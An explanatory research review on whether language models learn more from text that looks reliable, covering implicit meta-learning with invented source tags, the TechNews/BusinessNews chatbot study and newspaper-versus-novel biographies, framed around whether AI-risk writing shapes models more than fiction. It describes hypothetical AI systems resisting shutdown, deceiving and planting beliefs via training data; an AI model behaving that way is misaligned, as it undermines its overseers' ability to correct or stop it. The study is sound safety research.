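# Whether language models learn more from text that signals reliability or authority

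## The claim and the steps it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, again and again, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Developers train them on an enormous body of writing, and part of that writing is about artificial intelligence itself. It ranges, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), from fictional depictions of AI to technical papers on systems that scheme or cheat. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* counts *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the training texts, and TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, proposed that text predicting badly behaved AI may help to produce it. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.)

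Discussions of how writing about dangerous AI might affect language models often group fact and fiction together. Some experiments give a reason to separate them, because they suggest that a model learns a statement more fully when the surrounding text looks reliable. If that holds generally, a research paper warning that AI systems may deceive people should influence a model more than a film script about a murderous computer. This inference seems natural, but it depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

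### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, more than a trillion of them in the biggest models. Training consists of adjusting these numbers. The model makes its prediction at some point in a document, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually stands there, and an optimization procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the actual token would have been more probable. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the shift as a step downhill on a landscape whose height is the model's error. The usual measure of error at one position is

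loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens, weights).

Suppose a text begins "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the next word is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. If it gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and training has more to correct.

The formula has no term for truth. If a document reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", training on it makes "Rome" more probable at that point, just as it would a true word. Reliability can matter only indirectly, because one set of weights has to predict all the documents. A model whose weights place the tower in Paris can better predict travel guides, biographies of Gustave Eiffel and histories of the 1889 World's Fair. An isolated falsehood helps the model predict little beyond the document it appears in. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov,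 Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that the content of a Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful for predicting other text than the content of a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

The relevant property is consistency, meaning how well statements from one kind of source agree with the rest of the training data. A popular myth may be highly consistent but false. If a mark regularly appears with consistent text, training might lead the model to learn more from later text with the same mark. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because nobody designed the training to have that effect.

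Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs over general text, often trillions of tokens, and can take months. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers first remove menus and duplicates from this text and weight the mixture toward sources they rate highly, such as Wikipedia and books. This weighting gives reliable text an advantage because the model sees more of it. The claim examined here is that a model learns more from a reliable-looking page than from a dubious-looking one even when it sees both equally often.

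Midtraining is a shorter stage of training on selected text, typically with more code, mathematics or examples of instructions. Developers use the word loosely, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition that covers any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

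Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. It is used in post-training, and many experimenters use it because they cannot afford to repeat pretraining each time they test what a model learns from a document. In one variety, synthetic document fine-tuning, the experimenter trains the model on many machine-written documents that all take a chosen fact for granted, to try to make the model believe it.

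When someone pastes an article into a chat window and asks about it, the article becomes part of the prompt, the text the model processes as it answers. Researchers call this using information in context. Unlike training, it does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without the article. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context use in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts about nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), gave them to a model either as fine-tuning material or in the prompt, and then asked the same questions.

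Evidence that models discount unreliable sources in a prompt is weak evidence that they do so in training. When a page from a gossip site is in the prompt, the model can see the site's name as it uses the page. For the model to discount the same site during training, the name would have to affect what it learns from the page, or how it uses that information months later, when the name is no longer present.

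### What it means to internalize a statement

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model has internalized a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions later, with the text no longer in its context. Their example is the false sentence that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model recommends a flight to Rome when someone asks how to get to the tower, it has internalized the sentence. If it recommends Paris, it hasn't, even if it can recite the sentence word for word.

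Recitation is a poor test because next-token prediction trains for it directly. The travel question is better because the sentence contains nothing about travel, so the model has to use the supposed fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that they measure internalization in several tasks without defining it formally, and this report uses "belief" just as informally. A model believes that the tower is in Rome to the extent that it answers and reasons as though the tower were there.

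### Signals of reliability, and what "learning more" can mean

A reliability signal is any feature of a text that suggests how far to trust it. The experiments on this subject vary four kinds:

- **Source name or web address.** The same sentence can follow "wikipedia.org" or the address of a message board.
- **Register**, the style of a text as fitted to its setting. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) uses a ladder of four, rising in credibility from Twitter posts through web blogs and news reports to research papers.
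- **Named experts and institutions**, as when a text attributes a finding to a professor or a national laboratory.
- **An explicit disclaimer or genre label**, such as a warning that the following account is false, or the words "a novel" on a title page.

These are features of how a text looks. A fraudster can write in the style of a journal article, and a true report can appear on a disreputable site. The features also tend to occur together. A real journal article has the address, the style and the professors, so an experimenter who wants to know which of them matters has to separate them artificially. A web address can acquire its meaning for the model from the text it appeared with in earlier training data. The disclaimer differs because it states its meaning in words, and it works only if the model applies one sentence to what it learns from another.

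Experimenters measure "learning more" in three ways, which may not agree. The first is how much training on a statement a model needs before it answers questions about it correctly. For the second, they train the model on two conflicting claims, each in a different kind of source, such as that a bridge opened in 1931 and that it opened in 1947, and check which date the model gives afterwards. The third is how far a belief spreads to related answers and how well it holds up. For example, they might test whether a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome also puts the Tiber nearby, and whether it keeps to its answer when a user objects.

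Speed is the easiest of these to misread. A newspaper tends to put a person's name, age and job in one sentence, while a novelist may spread them across a chapter. A model could learn faster from the newspaper simply because the facts are closer together. The contest is closer to what people usually mean by believing one source over another, but it doesn't show whether the winning belief is robust. Spread and resistance probably matter most for what models come to think about AI, because a belief that appears only in answer to one familiar question is unlikely to affect much else.

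### The argument in four steps

Sincere AI risk writing, in what follows, means non-fiction that argues or reports that AI systems may deceive, seek power or resist control. The argument that it outweighs science fiction goes like this:

1. Models internalize reliable-looking text more than unreliable-looking text.
2. Sincere AI risk writing looks reliable, and fiction does not.
3. What a model believes about AI changes how it behaves as an AI.
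4. So sincere AI risk writing shapes models more than fiction does.

Two texts might convey the statement "advanced AI systems resist shutdown." One is a technical report from a research institute, with named authors and a methods section, that states it outright as a finding. The other is a novel in which a ship's computer learns that the crew mean to switch it off and seals the room where the switch is.

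Step 1 predicts that a model trained on the report will later treat the finding as true. For instance, if asked to plan a data centre, the model might recommend an off switch that the AI system cannot reach. The prediction is about learning in general, not AI in particular, but *Taken out of context* (2023) links it to the later steps. Claims about a particular AI system may be outdated, mistaken or dishonest, so a model can learn accurate facts about itself only if it learns that some sources are more reliable than others.

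Step 2 fits these two texts well because a text with a methods section is easy to tell apart from a story set aboard a ship. Real cases are less clear. Much sincere writing about AI risk appears in informal blog posts and forum comments, and some of it takes the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published one about a system named Agent-4, which likes succeeding at its tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. The scenario is a serious forecast, but a single page of it could pass for fiction. A novelist can also write a convincing laboratory memo. Step 2 depends on how the text looks to the model, so the writer's sincerity matters only as far as it shows in the text.

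Step 3 goes from what the model believes to how it behaves. Suppose the model has internalized the report's finding. The finding will change the model's own behaviour only if it bears on the role the model plays. It plausibly does, because post-training teaches the model to write the replies of an assistant, and the assistant is an AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. On this account, facts the model learns about the assistant inform how it writes the character, much as facts about sailors would inform how a novelist writes a sailor. A model that predicts that AI systems will resist shutdown may then write an assistant that resists.

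Even if the mechanism is real, it may be weak. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values, and that post-training, which rewards some kinds of conduct directly, matters much more. If so, the report and the novel would both have smaller effects, but we still wouldn't know which effect is larger.

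### Belief and disposition

The novel raises a different difficulty because its author does not assert that advanced AI systems resist shutdown. The sentence "the computer sealed the door" describes an invented ship, so the novelist is not lying if no such computer exists. A model that handled the book correctly would therefore have no claim about real AI systems to internalize from it, even though novels do contain true statements about the world, such as details of London's streets, and a novelist may privately hold views about real machines.

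The model might still learn something from the novel's scene, in which people announce that they will switch a machine off and the machine stops them. Training on the scene makes similar text more probable in similar contexts. If a later prompt has an engineer telling an AI system that it goes offline at five o'clock, the model may continue along the same lines. Transformer describes this as role-play, in which the model acts the part because the pattern predicts it and not because it "wants" anything. The model could copy the machine's conduct without believing that real machines behave that way, and if asked, it could still answer that real AI systems accept shutdown without fuss.

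So a model's beliefs are distinct from its dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways. A model can also believe that AIs behave in some way without behaving that way itself. A customs officer knows that travellers hide cigarettes but does not hide any, and a model that believes the report might respond by helping engineers build better off switches. TurnTrout makes the same distinction when answering readers of the 2025 post. The worry there is that training on statements that AI deceives could make a model deceive, whether or not it eventually finds out that deception exists.

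Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author. An author who knows that water boils at 100°C may deliberately have a character say it boils at 50°C. Similarly, a model might represent real AI systems accurately and still write an assistant based on the ship's computer.

This leaves a gap between steps 3 and 4. The first three steps describe how text shapes a model's beliefs and, through them, its conduct, and here the report has the advantage. Text can also affect conduct through imitation, without changing beliefs. The novel may have more influence this way, since it shows a machine acting, speaking and giving its reasons, while the report offers a summary. Step 4 follows only if imitation has no effect on conduct or a smaller effect than belief. Asking a model whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown tests what it believes. To find out what the model itself would do, a researcher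 has to put it in a situation where someone is about to switch it off.

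## Invented sources that are usually right or usually wrong

Wikipedia and 4chan are awkward to use as the good and bad sources in an experiment. Their pages differ in length, spelling, tone and subject, and a pretrained model has already seen both names many times. If it learns more from the Wikipedia page, any of these differences could be the cause. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their sources, each a string of six random characters. The strings meant nothing to the model until the experiment gave each one a record of being right or wrong, so any systematic difference in how the model later treated them had to come from that record. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, and an earlier version circulated in 2023.

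### Two tags and four aliases

The researchers call the strings define tags, because each one opens a definition. After the tag come a made-up alias and the name of the famous person to whom the alias refers. If the reliable tag is "ztrmqa" and the unreliable tag is "pvkolu", two definitions might read:

- ztrmqa xyz Cleopatra
- pvkolu abc Socrates

In stage 1, the model was trained on many definitions of both kinds, mixed with questions and answers that used only the aliases. The answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra, as in "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". The answers about abc did not fit Socrates and might, for instance, place abc in the United Kingdom. Every definition and every question was a separate document, so the model could use a definition to predict an answer only by storing the information in its weights. Connecting xyz with Cleopatra made the answers about xyz easier to predict,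 but connecting abc with Socrates made those about abc harder.

No document stated which tag was trustworthy. The model could learn this only from the pattern across a thousand aliases for each tag.

Stage 2 used the same two tags with new aliases and new people:

- ztrmqa bgn Darwin
- pvkolu qwe Curie

This time the training data contained no questions, so nothing in it confirmed that bgn was Darwin or contradicted the claim that qwe was Curie. The tag was the only hint about which definition to rely on. The researchers then asked the model about bgn and qwe. If the model answers "Scientist" when asked what qwe did, it is treating qwe as Curie, but if it answers "King", it has not internalized the definition.

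The people were the 4,000 most popular men and women, in equal numbers, in a large database of notable people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided them at random into groups, some of which served only for comparison:

| Stage | Definitions | Questions and answers in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | Agree with the definition | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | Conflict with the definition | 1,000 |
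| 1 | None | Use an alias | 400 |
| 1 | None | Use the real name | 400 |
| 2 | Reliable tag | None | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable tag | None | 320 |
| 2 | A tag new to the model | None | 320 |
| Test only | None | None | 240 |

The researchers used six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They kept the dates vague, writing a birth in 1812 as "19 century", because an exact birthday can identify someone and would have made the definition unnecessary. For each person in stage 1, they put five questions in the training data and kept the sixth for testing.

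The main model was Pythia, an open model, in its 2.8-billion-weight version. It went through the stage 1 data 20 times and the stage 2 data 10 times. The score was exact match, the share of test questions on which the model's answer was identical to an accepted one. The researchers ran the whole procedure 20 times, with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people each time, so a lucky string of characters could not have produced the result.

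### What the model took from each tag

After stage 1, the model answered held-out questions about people like xyz better than questions about people whose alias had no definition. It had combined the definitions with the questions, although it never saw them together. It did slightly worse on people like abc than on people with no definition, so it had partly internalized the unreliable definitions too, even though this hurt its predictions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply associated the alias with the wrong name because the two appeared side by side.

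The main result came after stage 2, when the model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the unreliable tag. The paper describes the differences as "small but significant", meaning statistically significant.

The gap appeared only when the model had to use the information. On the definitions, its loss was practically the same for both tags. It had learned to predict "Curie" after "pvkolu qwe" about as well as "Darwin" after "ztrmqa bgn", so a test of recitation would have shown no difference. Stage 2 also didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, since it included no questions whose answers could become easier to predict. The model must have learned to treat them differently in stage 1.

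That is why the researchers use the term meta-learning, or learning how to learn. MAML, a well-known meta-learning method, uses a purpose-built procedure to find weights from which later training works especially well. In Krasheninnikov's experiment, ordinary next-token training produced weights with a similar property.

The team also tested the aliases more directly, with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?" The model got fewer of these right overall, but the gap between the tags was substantially larger. Guessing may partly explain this. A model that knows nothing about an alias has little chance of guessing a name such as "Charles Darwin", but it can often guess a gender or an occupation, which raises the scores for both tags and hides some of the difference between them.

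On direct questions, the model did better on aliases defined with a tag it had never seen than on aliases defined with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag more, its results for the new tag should have fallen between those for the reliable and unreliable tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained the model on the data from both stages mixed together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

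One possible cause is interference. After 20 passes through the stage 1 data, each familiar tag was tied to a thousand old aliases, while a fresh tag was tied to none. The experiment did not test this explanation. Reliable tags ranked above unreliable ones in both kinds of question, but they did not rank above fresh tags in both. For the comparison between AI risk writing and fiction, the direct questions suggest that a report from an unknown institute would not lose influence for being unknown. A novel would lose influence only if the model had learned to discount novels, and pretraining may not teach this, since much of what a novel assumes about people and places is consistent with the rest of the training data.

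### When a good record outweighs the evidence

In the main experiment, each tag was either always right or always wrong. Few real sources are that consistent, so the researchers made a fraction α of the reliable tag's definitions agree with the questions in stage 1, and the same fraction of the unreliable tag's definitions conflict with them. Setting α = 1 gives the original experiment. At α = 0.5, each tag is right half the time, so it carries no information about whether a definition is correct.

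At α = 0.5 the tags made no difference, as expected, and the model internalized a definition according to whether the answers about that alias confirmed it. As α rose, the gap in internalization between the two tags widened. At α = 0.95 the tag had more influence than the answers. Even when the training questions contradicted a definition with the reliable tag, the model internalized it more than a definition with the unreliable tag that the questions confirmed.

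A strong enough reputation can therefore override direct evidence about a particular claim. If pretraining works the same way, a model may learn an error from a respected journal but not a correct claim from a disreputable forum. How much it learns from a blog post about AI risk would then depend more on how accurate similar-looking posts have been than on the post's own accuracy.

That record reflects how consistent a source is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model if they are widespread enough to look well supported. Fiction would have some of the same advantage if most stories agreed about how machines behave.

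The α = 0.5 condition also raises the question of how well models can sort right from wrong without any help from tags. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined this by training small models on contradictory answers to the same questions. The paper first corrects a flaw in the usual way of keeping score. Suppose half of the documents give the right answer and the other half are spread over N different wrong ones. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies assigns

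P(right answer) = 0.5 and P(each wrong answer) = 0.5/N.

When N is 2 or more, the right answer beats any single wrong one even if the model has no preference for truth. The researchers therefore added up the probability of all the wrong answers. By this stricter measure, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time when the errors were random, and models with between 3.5 and 26 million weights did no better than chance. The researchers also say that filtering by consistency might fail when errors agree with one another. Small models thus seem to be weak at sorting right answers from wrong ones by consistency alone, so a source's reputation could still matter.

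### Other conditions that change the effect

The standard definition gave the tag first, then the alias, then the person's name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders and found a clear effect only when the name came last. When the name came before the alias, the model mostly failed to use the definition. This matches the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the tag came after both the alias and the name, the effect vanished on direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones.

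The last of these results makes sense because the model predicts from left to right, so a tag at the end comes too late to help it predict the name. A source name at the top of a page can probably affect learning more than one in a closing credit line. But natural text repeats its facts in many orders, so word order is likely to matter less there than in a three-part definition.

Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning. Within the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights. It also appeared in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, another open family. The researchers expected such a trend because the set-up relies on knowledge from pretraining. A model that does not know that Socrates lived in Greece cannot notice that an answer about the United Kingdom conflicts with the definition.

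The evidence is weaker for T5, a model with a different design, in which one component reads the input and another writes the answer. The researchers count T5 as a successful replication in the main text, but the results in the appendix are much more doubtful. When they trained T5 on all the data at once, something like the effect appeared while accuracy was falling, and they write that it is not clear what is going on. They saw no effect in the two-stage version with questions about films and books.

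The Pythia models also showed the effect on the second dataset, which asked about the publishers, directors, release dates and other details of about 6,900 creative works, such as films and books. The effect looked smaller on the ordinary questions, and among the GPT-Neo models only the largest showed it. The researchers report that it also appears with a wording closer to real prose, in which the tag was followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

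The effect did not require pretraining. In one toy task, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question listed eight numbers and asked whether the alias's number was among them. A tiny model that started from random weights showed a weak but statistically very clear effect over 50 runs. In a version of the task described in the appendix, the model was given more questions about each alias. Its accuracy rose to around 99% and the definitions stopped making any difference, evidently because the model could work out the number from the questions alone.

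This suggests that a source's reputation matters most where other evidence is scarce, as with an obscure fact that appears on two web pages. Evidence about how AI systems behave in general may not be scarce, because models are trained on a vast number of documents of every kind that discuss or show it, including records of AI systems' actual behavior.

The effect also appeared outside language. The researchers built an image task in which a grid of nine handwritten digits served as the alias, a grid of labels as the person, and a row of black and white squares along the top as the tag. An image-recognition network with 28.6 million weights learned more from definitions marked with the reliable pattern when it had at least 50 pairs to learn from, and the effect grew with the number of pairs. Implicit meta-learning therefore does not depend on anything specific to language, such as an understanding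 of what a source is.

### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean. After stage 1, "ztrmqa" might stand for "it is true that" and "pvkolu" for "it is false that". The stage 2 text would then mean "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie", and a sensible reader would not treat qwe as Curie.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue, in a plain-language account of the paper, that knowing what "isn't" means doesn't fully explain the result. A model can use the word's meaning when the word is in front of it, but the tag is absent from the test, so its meaning would have to have affected what the model learned from the sentence during training. They also ran a version that skipped stage 1 and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model internalized the "is" statements better when the test asked directly who the alias was, but not when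 it asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived. The real words therefore produced only part of the effect that the random tags had produced.

Training can give a tag something like the meaning "true". *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to accept statements inside a "facts" tag. The researchers used each model's internal activity to estimate how false a statement is according to the model. In the trained models, false statements scored as much less false inside the tag than outside it, whereas in the original model they scored as false in both places. But the tag and the statement appeared together in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't address the objection about learning.

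A second hypothesis, selective retrieval, is that the effect arises when the model answers questions. The model would store both kinds of definition, but in slightly different ways because their tags differ. During stage 1, it would learn to retrieve the definitions with the reliable tag, because only those help it answer. It would then store new definitions in the same way as old ones with the same tag, and so continue to retrieve those with the reliable tag rather than the others.

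To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probe took the activations for a question about an alias and predicted which tag had introduced that alias in training. If the model uses the tag to determine whether to apply a definition when it answers, the activations should contain information about the tag.

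The probe failed with the standard word order and could not even detect whether the alias had a definition in the training data. It succeeded when the definition began with the alias and the tag came second, yet implicit meta-learning occurs with both orders. So the effect does not seem to require the model to identify, while answering, which tag a definition had. A failed probe is limited evidence, because a model can hold information in a form that a linear probe misses. Still, *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six successive stages and found that its activations encode, along a straight line, how recently it had trained on the material in question. Although this finding concerns the time of learning rather than the source, it makes the probe's failure to detect the tags a little more surprising.

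The researchers also consider a modified version in which the model retrieves only from the place where reliable definitions are stored, and gets random noise for every other alias. They find this plausible but are unsure why the model would then show no sign of having retrieved noise.

The hypothesis with the most support concerns gradients. For each document, training computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that points in the direction in which the error on that document rises fastest. Training then moves the weights a small step the other way. Write g_D for the gradient of a definition, g_Q for the gradient of a question about the same alias, and η for the size of the step. By a standard approximation, a step on the definition changes the error on the question like this:

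new error on question ≈ old error on question − η (g_D · g_Q).

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when both gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Learning the definition improves the model's answers to the question if the gradients are aligned, but if they are at right angles, the model memorizes the definition and answers no better than before. This matches the stage 2 result, where the model memorized the definitions equally well but used them unequally.

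Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the average alignment in a group of definitions as

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ).

There are n definitions in the group and k questions about each alias. ∇Defᵢ is the gradient of definition i, ∇QAᵢⱼ is the gradient of the j-th question about the same alias, and ρ measures how similar two gradients are. The formula averages the similarity between each definition's gradient and the gradients of the questions about its alias, first over the questions and then over the definitions.

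The team computed this for the people of stage 2 at a point when the model had trained only on stage 1. Definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. This was true when ρ was the inner product and when it was cosine similarity, which considers only direction and ignores length. A third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference or the opposite one. The researchers put this down to length, and the algebra bears them out:

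‖g_D − g_Q‖² = ‖g_D‖² + ‖g_Q‖² − 2 (g_D · g_Q).

Long gradients can lie far apart while pointing in similar directions, and the gradients for the reliable tag were longer.

The measurement is good evidence that the difference exists in how the model learns, before retrieval, but it doesn't explain why stage 1 aligns the gradients. To a first approximation, the inner product measures how much learning a definition helps with a question, so a larger value for the reliable tag comes close to restating the effect.

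The researchers suggest that implicit meta-learning may come from a known side effect of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. According to earlier theoretical work, this procedure tends to settle on weights for which different batches give similar gradients, especially when batches are small. If this tendency causes implicit meta-learning, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and it practically disappeared when one batch held about 16,000 documents, nearly the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy also fell on every group of questions, so the test cannot separate a loss of meta-learning from a general loss of learning. A smaller Pythia model also showed signs that the trend might reverse at the smallest batch size.

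Which account is right matters a good deal for AI risk writing and fiction. If a model discounts unreliable text while learning from it, a novel's claims about machines will have little influence on its answers. Under selective retrieval, the claims are stored in the weights but not used to answer the usual kind of question, and a different prompt, such as a request to play a character, could bring them out.

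Krasheninnikov and colleagues name the lack of a conclusive explanation as the chief limitation of their work. They also stress that they used only toy datasets. The definitions are three words long, each source has one tag in one fixed place, and the claims concern made-up aliases that the model has no prior information about. In pretraining, claims concern things the model has already learned something about, and they come from sources whose markers vary and overlap. A small effect under clean conditions could disappear there, or it could grow, since larger models showed more of it and pretraining offers far more evidence about each source.

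### TechNews, BusinessNews and sixty chatbots

A second experiment on invented sources comes from *Taken out of context*, a September 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and seven colleagues about whether models can learn facts about themselves from their training data. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots.

Two fictional news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. TechNews might report that a chatbot replies in German, while BusinessNews reports that the same chatbot replies with the opposite of whatever adjective it receives. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source attached, each of which agreed with one of the two reports. These descriptions served the same purpose as the questions and answers had for Cleopatra.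 A source's reliability was the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it. For the other 20 chatbots, the training data contained only the two conflicting reports. After training, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots do.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers matching TechNews (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.98 (0.02) |
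| 90% | 10% | 1.00 (0.00) |
| 75% | 25% | 0.92 (0.06) |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 (0.07) |

The figures are averages over five training runs. When one source was more reliable, the model almost always favored it. Even when TechNews was wrong about a quarter of the chatbots, the model favored it in 92% of the contests.

These numbers are much larger than the gaps in the experiment with aliases, but the two experiments measure different things. Each chatbot has two rival descriptions, and the model can give only one. If the model always gives the more probable answer, even a slight preference for one source's descriptions will produce a score near 100%. The aliases had no rival definitions, so their scores reflect how much the model learned from each definition. The chatbot result shows which source the model favors when two conflict, but not how strongly.

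The source names are a further complication, because "TechNews" sounds like the better authority on chatbots and was also the more reliable source in every condition where the two differed. In the last row of the table, where the sources were equally good, the model still favored TechNews 60% of the time. The name may have given it a small advantage, but not nearly enough to explain scores above 90%.

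It is also unclear how the model did this. The researchers trained it on all of the material together, and the test asked for the same kind of unattributed description that it had practised on. The model could have learned a rule for answering, roughly "an unattributed description repeats what TechNews said", without ever learning less from BusinessNews. The two-stage design with aliases is meant to separate such possibilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that one kind of inference explains both experiments. The model sees statements from a source, sees other data that agree or conflict with them, and infers the level of reliability that best explains the pattern. This describes what the model achieves, and any of the mechanisms above could produce it.

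The model had to state the chatbot's task but never had to carry it out. For example, it could score a point by answering, in English, that the chatbot speaks German. *Taken out of context* says explicitly that the experiment did not test whether a reliable source can change a model's behaviour. The team also ran some early experiments in which the model had to behave the way the more reliable source described, but calls the results inconclusive.

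The same paper gives a reason to expect such a test to be harder. In another experiment, without rival sources, the researchers trained models on descriptions of seven chatbots, then asked each model to respond as one of them. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, so the model had to answer "What's the weather like today?" in German, though the prompt mentioned only the chatbot's name. With one sentence about each chatbot repeated 300 times in the training data, GPT-3 succeeded in at most 6% of cases, against 2% with no training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 different paraphrases instead, it succeeded in 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots' responses raised the score further. Stating what a chatbot does was much easier, and with enough data even the smallest models did it about as well as the largest.

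A model can therefore describe what an AI system does long before that information affects how it plays the system. Models had been able to act on a description only when their data included paraphrases, and the data for TechNews and BusinessNews contained none.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, can close this gap abruptly. The researchers took a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights that had been trained on descriptions of the seven chatbots, gave it a prompt that invoked Pangolin, and asked for a film review. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more for being in German, though the prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, 88% of the model's reviews were in German. A second model, whose training data had left out the descriptions of Pangolin, never learned to answer in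 German. After the reinforcement learning, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots. Training text about an AI system can therefore have almost no effect on a model's behavior until a later stage of training rewards the behavior it describes. There was no competing description of Pangolin, so the result cannot show whether a more reliable source would be more likely to have this influence.

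Both experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have directly replicated either one on a larger model or on ordinary text in 2025 or 2026. The closest related work, a 2024 study cited by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that the model answered questions about them better. But the study counted a document as useful if its subject came up often in the training data, whether or not the document's claims agreed with other text.

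## The same person described in newspaper style and in novel style

The random tags and fictional news sites meant nothing to a model until an experimenter gave them a track record. But a pretrained model has already processed many newspapers and novels, and it may have learned to treat their styles differently before any experiment begins. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Formality is Favored*. They trained a model on contradictory biographies of invented people, one version in newspaper style and one in novel style, then checked which version the model gave. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing.

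### A thousand people with two lives each

The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to help invent 1,000 people with five facts each: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. None shares a name with a celebrity, so the model being tested had no earlier knowledge that could contradict the biographies. To compare two styles, the researchers gave each person a second set of facts that differed from the first on all five points. They presented the first set in five short texts in one style and the second set in five short texts in the other.

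Each style had 50 templates with gaps for the name and the five facts. A newspaper-style biography of Olivia Hamilton begins "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing, China". Her novel-style biography begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803" and gives her birthplace as Paris. Other contests used the styles of scientific reports and social media. One compared correctly spelled texts with texts containing misspellings such as "hiyer edukashun".

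The main model was Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which went through the biographies five times. Afterwards, the researchers compared pairs of plain test sentences, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is May 29, 2012" and the same sentence with the date from the novel version. They summarized the results in a preference score:

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[p(Aᵢ) > p(Bᵢ)].

A and B are the two styles, and N is the number of pairs. Aᵢ is the test sentence that agrees with style A's version of fact i, and Bᵢ is the one that agrees with style B's. The fine-tuned model assigns each sentence a probability p, and the bracket is 1 when Aᵢ is more probable than Bᵢ and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no preference between the styles.

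Each fact here has exactly one competing version, so the score avoids the problem of split probabilities that *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* points out.

| Contest (score for the style named first, in %) | Average | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Subject | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper vs novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
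| Scientific report vs novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| Newspaper vs social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Scientific report vs social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Newspaper vs scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| Social media vs novel | 50.2 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| Good vs poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 |

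### Formal against informal

Newspapers and scientific reports both beat novels and social media, but newspapers did no better than scientific reports, and social media did no better than novels. Li and colleagues give no error bars, but with 1,000 people, the random pairing of facts would typically shift the score for one kind of fact by about 1.6 points, so the two averages near 50% are indistinguishable from no preference.

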